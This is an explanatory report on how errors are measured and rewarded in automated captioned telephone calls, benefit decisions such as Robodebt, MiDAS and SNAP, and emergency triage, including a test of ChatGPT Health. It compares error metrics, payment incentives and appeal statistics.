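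| Payment per minute | Automatic captions | With a captioner | Supplement for better-paid captioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $1.30 | $1.30 | None |
| First year of the new plan | $1.17 | $1.35 | $0.21 |
| From July 2026 | $0.95 | $1.45 | $0.23 |

Companies now get the supplement only for captioners who earn at least $18.38 an hour. The new prices have narrowed the gap in profit between software and captioners but haven't closed it. If automatic captions still cost the 65 cents a minute that companies projected for 2024, and the cost of captioners has risen with inflation, a company makes about 30 cents a minute from software and about 3 cents from a captioner, or 26 cents with the supplement.

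These payments reward a company for using a person, but neither depends on caption accuracy. A company that halved its serious errors would still earn $0.95.

### What does word error rate miss?

MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (June 2024) confirmed that there was still no standard for caption accuracy or delay, 20 years after captioned calls began in the United States. The report came from a group of captioning companies, researchers and advocates for deaf and hard-of-hearing people convened by MITRE, most of whom favored using word error rate to measure quality for the time being.

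Word error rate counts all missing words equally, even when one reverses the meaning of a sentence. Suppose a pharmacist says, "Um, do not take it with aspirin." If the captions drop either "um" or "not," one word in seven is wrong, for a word error rate of 14%. But if they drop "not," the reader sees "Um, do take it with aspirin."

MITRE's group acknowledges this weakness but says that averaging over a large test partly makes up for it. That works if the systems being compared make the same mix of errors. But the group also notes that people and software make different types of error, so a system with a lower word error rate could still drop "not" more often.

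One alternative the group discussed, VIME (visible, invisible, minor and essential), sorts errors by whether the reader would notice them. A visible error produces obvious nonsense, which is annoying but prompts the reader to ask the speaker to repeat the sentence. An invisible error leaves a grammatical sentence that fits the conversation but means something else, like the advice about aspirin. An essential error is a plausible but wrong detail, such as a time, name or amount, as when "fifteen" becomes "fifty". VIME doesn't yet include a weight for each category.

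Live television has a more developed system. The NER model, which Pablo Romero-Fresco and Juan Martínez Pérez devised for live subtitles, deducts points for errors according to their effect on meaning:

NER score = (N − E − R) ÷ N × 100

N is the number of words in the captions, E is the total deduction for editing errors, such as leaving out important information, and R is the total deduction for recognition errors. The deduction is 0.25 points for a minor error, 0.5 for a standard one and 1 for a serious one, which gives the viewer false information. There is no deduction for dropping "um". A score of 98% is the usual benchmark for acceptable live captions, and Canada's broadcasting regulator adopted it for live English-language programs in 2019. The FCC added quality rules for American television captions in 2014, but they don't include a percentage.

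NER is better than word error rate for this purpose, but the 98% level would be dangerously loose on the telephone. It allows 20 points of deductions per 1,000 words, which could be 80 minor errors that a reader might barely notice or 20 serious ones. At 150 words a minute, that many serious errors would mean about three false statements every minute. A telephone standard based on NER would therefore need a separate limit on serious errors.

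The same accuracy figure can also mean different things under different measures. A word error rate of 5%, which companies usually advertise as 95% accuracy, means seven or eight wrong words a minute at that speed. MITRE's group warned that a system scoring 85% to 95% by word error rate might score 97% to 99% by a more lenient measure, which could make it look better than it is.

The main obstacle to weighting errors is the labor involved. Software can calculate word error rate in seconds, but a person has to judge how serious each error is, and two panels of judges may disagree. The group considered automatic alternatives, including ACE, developed in Rochester, New York, which scores errors by how predictable the missing word was and how far the caption strayed from its meaning. In a study of deaf and hard-of-hearing people, ACE predicted their ratings of captions better than word error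 rate did. But ratings can miss serious errors, because a reader who doesn't know that "not" is missing may rate the caption highly.

Grading only the words that matter most would cost less. Testers could write scripts with a known number of doses, dates, amounts and negatives, then count how many appeared correctly in the captions. This wouldn't measure overall quality, but the FCC could use it to set a limit on the rate of serious errors.

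### Would a switch to a human captioner help?

In May 2024, groups representing deaf and hard-of-hearing people petitioned the FCC to require every captioning company to let users choose a human captioner at the start of a call or switch to one partway through. They also asked for performance standards that apply equally to people and software, and for a halt to new approvals of companies that use only software.

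The company replies summarized in TDIforAccess' *Reply Comments of Accessibility Organizations* (2024) followed business interests fairly closely. CaptionCall, Hamilton Relay and the makers of CapTel, which use captioners, supported the switch. CaptionCall was also willing to explore selling captioners' services to companies that had none. Nagish, which relies on software, objected to the fixed cost of call centers and argued that users who want a person can choose another company. ClearCaptions has captioners but uses its own AI system to decide which calls they get. It argued that users, particularly older ones, might find the choice confusing or choose badly.

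The argument from competition is weak. Nobody can change companies during a call to a doctor, and people in prisons and emergency shelters may have to use whichever company the institution picked. The claim about confusion deserves more attention than the groups gave it. They called it offensive and replied that users know best when captions have failed because they are the ones trying to read them.

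Users will notice visible errors, such as a screen full of nonsense, before any company does. But they may have no reason to press a button when the caption reads "do take it with aspirin" and the speaker said "don't." A switch would help people who can't follow their captions but would do little about captions that are fluent and wrong. Many users can hear part of the conversation and will catch some of these errors, though those with the least hearing will catch the fewest.

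With ClearCaptions' approach, software might detect a bad line or a low-confidence word that the user can't see, but the company profits when it decides that a call doesn't need a person. The FCC could require both software that can send a call to a captioner and a way for users to overrule the software. As TDIforAccess points out, every switch would also produce useful data about where automatic captions fail.

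Companies also argue that automation is cheaper, faster and more private. The lower cost is well documented, and so is the speed, at least in the lab. The privacy benefit is less certain. With automatic captions, no stranger listens to the call, which may matter a great deal to someone discussing a diagnosis, but the company can still store the conversation. According to the FCC's *Grant of Certification for CaptionCall, LLC* (2025), CaptionCall reported that it and MachineGenius, which it had bought, had broken relay rules, including by improperly keeping the content of conversations. CaptionCall and its parent settled these and other violations in 2024 for a $5 million penalty and a $12 million reduction in payments from the fund.

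### Whose speech do automatic captions get wrong?

Captions show the other person's words, so their accuracy depends on whom the user calls. Even if captions are accurate on average, a user whose daughter has a strong accent, or whose husband slurs his speech after a stroke, could get poor captions on the calls that matter most to them.

Captioners plausibly help in these cases because the software hears their familiar voices instead of the unfamiliar one.

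ClearCaptions has a commercial interest in praising its software, but it told the FCC that dialects, accents, noise and "non-standard speech" can cause problems for the software, and that such calls should go to human captioners. It also reported that 89% of the automatic calls it evaluated in June 2021 reached 95% accuracy, which suggests that about one in nine did not. Nagish reported an average of 95% in laboratory tests. TDIforAccess replied that a high average is little comfort to people whose own calls are captioned badly.

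Software can make fewer errors than human captioners on average and still give some callers worse captions. Suppose captioners get 10% of words wrong on every call, while software gets 5% wrong on nine calls in ten and 25% wrong on the tenth. The software's average error rate is lower, at 7%, but one caller in ten now gets two and a half times as many errors as before.

Independent evidence on the size of the gap is old. Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from five large technology companies on recorded interviews and found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has since improved so much that neither figure indicates how current products perform. The gap may have narrowed, but a single average across all speakers can't show whether it has.

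In its January notice *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), which has the same title as the June order, the FCC wrote that automatic captions often approach or surpass human accuracy. It based this partly on lab tests of four companies approved in 2024. It compared their results with "aggregate" results for the industry, which is the wrong comparison for a user whose calls are unusual.

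MITRE's group proposed a better test. It would match the mixture of topics and phone lines in real calls, but give extra weight to rare but important calls, such as those to 911. The speakers would include elderly people, children under eight and people with deaf accents. If the lab published results for each kind of voice, users could see which company suited the people they call. However, the group's members split between two proposals for how much to publish.

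### What has the FCC decided since?

The FCC has moved from temporary approvals to long ones. In June 2025, it certified CaptionCall for five years, for both human and automatic captions. ClearCaptions received the same certification in March 2026, according to the FCC's *Grant of Certification for ClearCaptions, LLC* (2026). Neither notice cites an accuracy test. The FCC relied on the companies' descriptions of how they would meet the standards, their annual reports and their compliance records. Conditional approval was supposed to let the FCC verify performance on real calls, but these notices don't report how the captions performed on them.

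Another approval has stayed conditional for longer than planned. In January 2024, Global Caption got a two-year certification to serve prisons, where users can't choose among providers. The FCC's *Extension of Conditional Certification of Global Caption, Inc* (2026) extends it to June 2027 because the agency needs more time to consider the company's application.

In its January notice, the FCC said its numerical standards for captions were still in development, more than five years after it had proposed them. It mentioned the 2024 petition in a footnote but did not report a decision on it.

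Most of that notice concerns other services, including IP Relay, which lets people with hearing or speech disabilities type their side of a call. A captioner, or more recently software, reads their words aloud and turns the reply into text. In late 2024, the FCC conditionally approved two companies to do this with software alone, again before it had a measure of accuracy. The risk is higher than with captioned calls because most IP Relay users can't check the text by listening.

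The FCC is asking many of the right questions about IP Relay, including whether its accuracy standard should be stricter, whether to publish test results and whether companies that fall short should lose money. It is also asking whether every company should have to offer a human option. In January 2026, only T-Mobile provided IP Relay with human assistants. The fund pays $2.27 a minute for IP Relay whether a person or software does the work, the same arrangement that made captioners a poor investment for captioning companies.

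## What have automated benefit decisions shown about errors at scale?

The FCC never set a limit on caption errors. Food assistance in the United States has a numerical limit on errors, but that limit can reward states for turning eligible people away. Two earlier failures, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, show that an agency can keep making serious errors for a long time when it mainly hears about the ones people challenge.

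### What does a benefits decision involve?

Software that calculates benefits correctly can still fail at other parts of adjudication, the process of deciding a case. Adjudication involves gathering evidence and applying rules, some of which require discretion, such as judging whether someone had a good reason to leave a job. The agency must then explain its decision well enough for the person to challenge it, and someone independent must hear the appeal.

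Rule-based software follows instructions that people wrote in advance, such as "if the claimant doesn't reply within 10 days, find fraud." It treats identical facts the same way, so one bad rule harms everyone it applies to. Risk-scoring software, like the product Nevada and West Virginia bought, uses past cases to estimate how likely a new one is to contain a mistake. Language models can read a rambling letter or a photographed payslip and draft an explanation, but they may misread one payslip and not the next, so a few test cases are less likely to reveal their errors.

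Robodebt and MiDAS were both rule-based, and a federal judge described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." They are still relevant to newer systems because most of the harm came from instructions that the software followed correctly, and a language model that followed the same instructions would have done the same harm.

### How did Robodebt create debts that people didn't owe?

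Between 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used tax records to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each two-week period, but the tax records gave annual totals. The department divided each total evenly across the year, a method called income averaging, and treated differences from the person's reported income as evidence of a debt.

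Suppose a student receives benefits for the first half of the year and truthfully reports no income. She then leaves benefits, works full time and earns A$26,000. Averaging her income over the year assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she appears to have been overpaid in all 13.

Income averaging works for people with steady wages, who are the least likely to need benefits for part of a year. It was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation).

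Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask the employer for payslips. Robodebt largely removed that step and left recipients to disprove the debt themselves. Few could do so easily, because the department looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Some couldn't respond to the letters at all because of disability or distress, as Community Legal Centres Australia describes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

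*Accountability and justice*, which called for the inquiry, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, and by the end of 2016 the Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism, but the department kept using averages as the sole basis for debts for almost three more years. When it lost a case, it could cancel that person's debt and keep pursuing everyone else's. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that officials tell senior staff about significant tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance rulings on social security.

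The Independent puts total redress at about A$2.4 billion, made up of A$1.76 billion in debts that the government canceled or refunded, A$112 million in earlier compensation, and A$475 million that the Federal Court approved in June 2026. According to *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (The New Daily, 2026), about 125,000 registered claimants will share the A$475 million, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. The New Daily also reports that some of those affected went without food or took their own lives.

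### How did MiDAS find fraud without evidence of intent?

Michigan's unemployment agency also averaged people's income, but it went further and accused people of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could decide fraud cases without human involvement.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes the process. MiDAS compared claimants' records with information from employers and sent a questionnaire when it found a discrepancy. If the claimant didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, the system issued a finding of fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant said that any false statement was unintentional. MiDAS had no means of assessing intent, which fraud requires.

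Many people never saw the questionnaire. It often concerned benefits that had ended months or years before, and the agency posted it to an online account the person no longer checked or mailed it to an old address. After 30 days without an appeal, MiDAS billed the person for the overpayment plus penalties of up to four times that amount. If the person didn't pay, MiDAS intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

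The agency recorded one plaintiff, Khadija Cole, as earning exactly $733.45 in every week from April 5 to June 28, 2014, and demanded repayment of $4,706 in benefits plus $18,824 in penalties. Cole later admitted fraud while settling the debt in bankruptcy, so her file doesn't prove that she was innocent. But 13 weeks of identical earnings suggest that the agency averaged a total instead of checking what she earned each week.

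MiDAS also lacked information that claimants had given the agency. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprinted Detroit Free Press investigation, found that some records were lost or corrupted in the move from the old computer and that MiDAS couldn't read certain scanned documents. The system accused one landscaping worker of fraud although he had accurately reported quitting his job.

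An administrative law judge blamed that error on a "glitch" in MiDAS in April 2014, more than 15 months before the agency turned off automatic fraud decisions. The state's consultant, CSG, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review. But CSG also advised the agency to average earnings in some cases and to make staff less reluctant to find fraud.

In May 2015, two advocates for unemployed workers, Luke Shaefer and Steve Gray, sent the US Department of Labor a memo that Gerdes (2016) reprints in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*. The memo described a pattern that anyone could see was suspicious without understanding the software. In 2014, they wrote, Michigan's agency had established more than five times its usual number of fraud cases, although new claims had fallen to a 40-year low.

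The agency also had a financial reason not to check its fraud accusations closely. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the agency could keep part of what it collected, and that a state fund that received penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016.

### How often was MiDAS wrong?

The usual answer is 93%, but that comes from a partial review in 2016. The final results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency reexamined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed:

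| How the agency originally decided the case | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency reversed 43,928 findings, or 70%, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that human involvement helped, though those cases may have been different from the start. The agency still couldn't defend more than two in five of those findings, perhaps because staff sometimes applied the same rules as the computer.

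A reversal didn't always mean the claimant had done nothing wrong. The agency says that in most reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Other reversals reflected missing evidence. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of that year's reversals to averaging wages over a quarter, a practice the Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed those cases unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and some of the claimants may have committed fraud. The 85% is therefore best read as the share of accusations the agency couldn't support, which is still serious because each accusation could cost someone thousands of dollars.

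Michigan's unemployment agency promised $20.8 million in refunds. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement in a separate class action, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims in Bauserman v. State* (2024). This was more than eight years after the automatic decisions stopped. By the agency's count, about 40,000 people had been wrongly accused, but only a little over 3,000 qualified for a payment, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*. The settlement covered only people who had lost money without a chance to defend themselves, which excluded those who had spent months fearing a $20,000 bill but lost no money.

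### Would a reliability test have caught these failures?

A small test would have been enough to reveal MiDAS's errors. If 85% of the computer's findings were unsupportable, a random sample of ten would have contained eight or nine bad ones on average. The chance of finding two or fewer would have been less than 1 in 100,000.

A system's measured accuracy depends on what the testers treat as the right answer. If they had checked only whether MiDAS followed the agency's rules, its default findings of fraud would have counted as correct, because the rules called for them. Robodebt could have passed the same kind of test by correctly dividing every annual income by 26. A useful test would have compared the system's decisions with those of experienced caseworkers who had the payslips and could call the claimant.

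| Failure | Would a test against full investigations have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Averaged income differed from actual income (both systems) | Yes, if the test included people with irregular work |
| MiDAS couldn't read some records | Yes, if the test used real files |
| MiDAS treated silence as fraud | Yes, if testers contacted the people who hadn't replied |
| Michigan sent notices that people never saw | Only if the test included the notices |
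| Robodebt raised debts without legal authority | No |
| Michigan seized money before a hearing and charged fourfold penalties | No |

Australia could easily have tested income averaging, because investigators had already collected payslips in many earlier cases. The department could have averaged those people's annual incomes and compared the resulting debts with the debts calculated from their payslips.

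But Robodebt would have been unlawful even with a good test result. The official summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the latest compensation, refers to "ministerial incompetence" and to a failure by ministers and public servants to find out that the scheme was unlawful. Even if averaging had been 99% accurate, the department would have needed legal authority to use an estimate as proof of a debt. The royal commission therefore recommended that new policy proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on the question. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

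Penalties are also a policy choice, but they affect how reliable the system needs to be. A mistaken request for a payslip wastes an hour of someone's time, while a mistaken finding of fraud with a fourfold penalty can bankrupt them. Fraud findings should therefore meet a much stricter threshold than payslip requests, even if the same software produces both.

### Why do appeals miss most errors?

A low number of successful appeals can hide many wrong decisions, although agencies often cite it as evidence that their decisions are sound. Suppose an agency makes 1 million decisions and wrongly denies benefits to 10,000 people, an error rate of 1%. If a tenth of those people appeal and all of them win, the agency would record 1,000 errors, miss the other 9,000, and could report an error rate of 0.1%.

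The invented figure of one in ten is realistic. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 MiDAS fraud cases. The agency later reversed 43,928 findings that nobody had appealed. Even if every appealed finding was wrong, appeals uncovered only about 10% of the bad findings.

Many people learned of the decision only when the state took their tax refund, after the deadline to appeal had passed, so their failure to appeal didn't mean they accepted it. The notices explained why the agency thought it had overpaid someone but not why it thought they had lied, which made it hard to write a convincing appeal. Shaefer and Gray also noted that an accusation of fraud disqualified people from the state's free help with appeals.

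The rate of appeals can fall while decisions get worse, so a manager who watches only that rate could wrongly conclude that people are more satisfied. Michigan's agency issued about 590,000 determinations in 2014 and denied benefits in 70% of them, the highest rate on record. It received 6.4 appeals per 100 determinations, down from an average of 8.4 over the previous two decades.

The share of appeals that succeed is also a misleading measure of overall error, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and often bring evidence the agency hasn't seen. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, and sided with the agency in 21% of other cases. The 8% figure should have caused concern, but it doesn't mean that 92% of all fraud findings were wrong. The 92% also includes cases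 that judges modified or sent back. The agency said judges reversed or modified 41% of the decisions they heard in the year to September 2016, and that figure can't be applied to unappealed decisions either.

A better way to measure the error rate is to pick decisions at random, including ones nobody has challenged, and have experienced staff decide them again from scratch. In the hypothetical agency, rechecking 2,000 decisions would turn up about 20 wrongful denials. That would put the true rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%, with 95% confidence, and rule out the 0.1% estimated from appeals. Appeals are still useful for finding new kinds of error, and a single well-explained ruling can reveal a fault that affects thousands of people.

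### What does the SNAP payment error rate reward?

SNAP already uses random rechecks, which makes its payment error rate a much better measure of errors than a count of appeals. The latest national rate, 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, was slightly below the previous year's 10.93%, according to USDA (2026). Only ten states were below 6%, the level at which cost-sharing starts under the 2025 law. The new rates are weak evidence of how states have responded to the law, because Congress passed it near the end of that fiscal year, as APHSA's *Special Statement* (2026) points out.

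The rate covers the whole service, whether a person or a computer made the mistake. This is a strength, since a state can't escape it by changing technology. But the rate measures money rather than households, so a national rate of 10.62% doesn't mean that one household in ten received the wrong amount. In Maryland in 2024, overpayments equaled 8.85% of benefits and underpayments 4.79%, for a total of 13.64%, according to leppekja's *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?* A $400 error for one family counts as much as $100 errors for four families, although the four errors may do more harm in total. The rate also excludes small errors. The cutoff was $57 in 2025, so it would miss a $50 loss, which a household with little money for food may notice.

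The more serious problem is still that the error rate leaves out wrongful denials. If a state isn't sure about a household's income and approves it for $300 too much, the $300 counts as an error, but the rate doesn't change if the state wrongly rejects the household.

This is dangerous because a state's share of benefit costs rises from 5% to 10% when its error rate reaches 8%, and to 15% when it reaches 10%. Suppose a state issues $1 billion in benefits with $102 million in errors, a rate of 10.2%, and so owes $150 million. Households with irregular work receive $20 million of those benefits, of which $5 million is overpayment. If the state makes the paperwork so difficult that all these households drop out, errors fall to $97 million on $980 million in benefits. The state's official error rate drops to 9.9%, and it owes $98 million. It has saved $52 million by withholding $15 million that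 people were entitled to.

There is no evidence yet that a state has deliberately rejected doubtful cases to lower its official error rate, and most caseworkers would presumably object. However, leppekja notes that some states have misreported cases to lower their error rates, when less money was at stake. A state could also end up rejecting doubtful cases by accident if it trained or tuned software to minimize the official rate, because the software would learn that a rejection never raises that rate.

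Chance also affects which states owe money, because states estimate their error rates from a sample of cases. Nebraska's rate was 5.9%, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025*. A state at 5.9% may be no more accurate than one at 6.1%, but only the state at 6.1% would owe 5% of its benefit costs. For the first year, states can choose between their 2025 and 2026 rates, Grocery Dive reports, which reduces the effect of one unlucky sample.

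The simplest fix would be to recheck a sample of denials as well, estimate how much money eligible people should have received, and add that amount to the error total. In the example, the $15 million would then raise the state's error rate instead of helping to lower it. This would be hard because rejected applicants may be difficult to find and their files are often incomplete. But without it, states have a financial incentive to make the errors that hurt poor families most.

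### Is Michigan's new SNAP tool likely to repeat MiDAS?

David Knezek, chief operating officer of Michigan's health department, told a state Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that staff could check relatively few SNAP cases by hand. States Newsroom reports that he hoped the department's AI case-reading tool, which runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, would eventually scan every case before any money went out and direct staff to those most likely to contain errors.

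Unlike MiDAS, the tool leaves decisions to staff and looks for mistakes before payment. Checking before payment should lead to fewer demands for money that people have already spent. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents benefit recipients, still wants to know how well the department has tested the tool.

Knezek's description is also concerning because he first said that the tool would find cases likely to have payment errors, and then that it would find those "most likely for fraud." MiDAS did enormous damage by treating the two as the same thing. Gilman points out that real fraud is rare, which makes it hard to detect reliably.

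Suppose a tool scans 1 million cases, catches 90% of the problems it looks for and wrongly flags 5% of the other cases. If 20% of cases contain a payment error, it flags 180,000 correctly and 40,000 wrongly, so 18% of its flags are false. If 1% involve fraud, it flags 9,000 correctly and 49,500 wrongly, so 85% are false. A tool with these error rates could therefore be reasonable for choosing which payslips to recheck but far too unreliable for deciding whom to accuse of fraud.

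Michigan's early results, $150,000 in potential payment errors from 17,500 reviews, are hard to interpret. If the households reviewed averaged $300 a month in benefits, one month of their benefits came to about $5.3 million, and the national error rate would predict roughly $560,000 in errors. On that rough estimate, the tool found just over a quarter of that amount. Michigan's cases may differ from the national average, and some of the potential errors may turn out to be correct payments. The state could estimate how many errors the tool misses by having staff recheck a few hundred random cases without seeing its output.

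### What does the guidance for Medicaid add?

States will soon face similar choices in Medicaid. Under new work requirements, they must repeatedly check whether many enrollees are working, studying or exempt, and some states will use AI to help. NACHC's *Use Case Best Practice Guide*, voluntary guidance for states and software developers, advises prohibiting fully automated denials. When information is missing or contradictory, the software should pause, ask for clarification or send the case to a person, and never deny coverage by default.

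Following that last rule would have prevented many of Michigan's false accusations, because MiDAS treated a missing reply as proof of fraud. The guide also recommends letting reviewers see the underlying evidence and overrule the software. It advises states to start with a pilot they can reverse, block denials during an appeal, and restore coverage quickly after a mistake.

The guide doesn't specify how accurate a system should be. It tells developers to stop automated action when uncertainty exceeds "predefined thresholds," but leaves developers and states to set those thresholds. It also recommends tracking errors and appeals, but doesn't require random checks of unappealed decisions. States should add those checks, because someone who loses coverage over a missing form may not find out until a pharmacist refuses to fill a prescription, and may never appeal.

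## How many missed emergencies are acceptable in triage, and does AI stay below that number?

Trauma surgeons have published a limit for missed emergencies, which allows up to 5% of severely injured patients to go to a hospital that isn't a trauma center. Real trauma systems often send a much larger share to those hospitals. AI chatbots have done well on textbook emergencies and badly on some that develop slowly, but the tests are too small to show whether any system would miss fewer than 5% of emergencies.

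### Why does catching more emergencies cause more false alarms?

Suppose 1,000 people call a helpline and 100 of them have an emergency. Software gives each caller a risk score from 0 to 100, and the helpline sends everyone at or above a cut-off to the emergency department.

| Cut-off | Emergencies missed, out of 100 | Other callers sent, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 45 |
| 60 | 12 | 180 |
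| 40 | 4 | 400 |
| 20 | 1 | 720 |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 60 catches 18 more emergencies and causes 135 unnecessary trips, or seven to eight trips per emergency. Lowering it from 40 to 20 catches only three more and causes 320 unnecessary trips, or more than 100 per emergency. The cut-off that minimizes expected harm depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary trip.

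The software is the same in every row. A vendor can reduce missed emergencies just by lowering the cut-off, so a miss rate means little without the over-triage rate.

Over-triage rates can also mislead, because researchers calculate them in two ways. At a cut-off of 60, the helpline sends 180 callers who don't have an emergency. They are 20% of the 900 callers without an emergency and 67% of the 268 callers it sends, and either percentage can be reported as the over-triage rate.

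### What miss rate do trauma systems accept?

In a 2014 handbook, the American College of Surgeons, which verifies US trauma centers, described under-triage of up to 5% as acceptable when a trauma system counts every severely injured patient who went to an ordinary hospital. The target is 1% or less if the system counts only those who then died of potentially preventable causes. To keep under-triage this low, the College accepted that 25% to 35% of the patients taken to a trauma center may not need one.

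Few published results come close. Schellenberg's *Trauma Team Activation* reports an under-triage rate of 16% at one center, counting badly injured patients who arrived without triggering the full trauma team. Only 14% of the under-triaged patients died or needed emergency surgery or a procedure to stop bleeding, so the rate of clearly dangerous misses was closer to 2%. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* reports that 24% of severely injured patients in Norway in 2023 had no trauma team waiting. Of the 254 patients missed, 38 died, 36 of whom were over 64.

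*Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) found that 63.5% of severely injured patients in Ontario between 2009 and 2020 first went to an ordinary hospital. These patients made up only about 10% of the injured people in the study who went to ordinary hospitals. The over-triage rate also depends on the denominator. Only 12.3% of patients with minor injuries went to a trauma center, but they made up 52.9% of the injured patients there. Anyone comparing an AI system with a human benchmark has to check that both rates use the same denominator.

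*Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* claims that no trauma system covering all hospitals in a region meets the American limit of 5%, or a Dutch limit of 10%, while keeping over-triage acceptable. A published limit is still useful because it makes the shortfall visible. When Ontario updated its ambulance guidelines, under-triage immediately fell by about 15% and then rose by 2.4% a year, which nobody would have noticed without measuring it.

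### How often do nurses and telephone lines miss emergencies?

The largest study of American triage nurses is *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023). It compared nurses' ratings with the care each patient went on to need, across 5.3 million visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California from 2016 to 2020. The nurses under-triaged 3.3% of all patients and over-triaged 28.9%, but they missed about a third of the critically ill patients.

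A review cited in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* judged out-of-hours telephone triage safe for 97% of all patients, 89% of urgent patients, and 46% of patients in studies of high-risk groups. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* followed about 40,000 callers to NHS 111, England's urgent care line.

| Human triage | Under-triaged, out of all patients | Missed, out of the most urgent patients |
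|---|---|---|
| Emergency nurses, Northern California | 3.3% | 34% |
| Out-of-hours telephone triage, several studies | 3% | 11% |
| NHS 111, suspected COVID-19 | 0.8% | 26% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because each study defined urgency differently. The miss rates also depend partly on hindsight. A patient who looked well at triage and collapsed an hour later counts as a miss for the nurse, although perhaps nobody could have predicted the collapse. Even a perfect triage system would therefore have a miss rate above zero.

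NHS 111 also provides evidence from real calls on triage led by software, though not by AI. Call handlers without medical training ask questions set by a computer program, and about half of callers then speak to a clinician, usually a nurse. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) linked 98,946 of these two-stage calls to hospital records. About 3,000 of the callers went to an emergency department within 24 hours and received one of its two most urgent ratings. The clinicians had told 16.4% of them that they could wait more than six hours. The study's figures imply a rate of about 5% for the call handlers.

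The handlers missed fewer emergencies because they sent far more people for urgent care. Only 21% of the callers they rated as needing care within two hours went to an emergency department, compared with 46% of those the clinicians rated that way. In effect, the handlers and their software used a lower cut-off for urgency. The comparison makes the handlers look slightly better than they were, because it leaves out callers they advised to look after themselves and never passed on.

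Sexton and colleagues also found that the clinician who took the call was one of the factors most strongly linked to under-triage, so "as good as a nurse" is as vague a standard as "as good as an interpreter." In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, physicians reviewed 1,294 recorded calls in Denmark. They found clinically relevant under-triage in 3.7% of calls handled by nurses with decision software and 7.3% of those handled by general practitioners, but the nurses were more likely to over-triage.

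### What did the ChatGPT Health study find?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it from January 9 to 11. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with test results or vital signs and one with only symptoms and history. They ran these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message included a remark that could bias the answer, such as one that played down the symptoms.

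That produced 960 answers. Each time, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had already agreed on the correct level, and for half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighboring levels. The results for the other half were:

| Correct level | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
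| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The over-triage was milder than some reports suggested. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reports that 64.8% of people with minor problems were told to seek immediate care. But according to the study, quoted in The Medical Republic's *‘Dangerous’: ChatGPT Health fails to spot half of emergency cases*, the chatbot mostly recommended a scheduled appointment and sent none of them to an emergency department.

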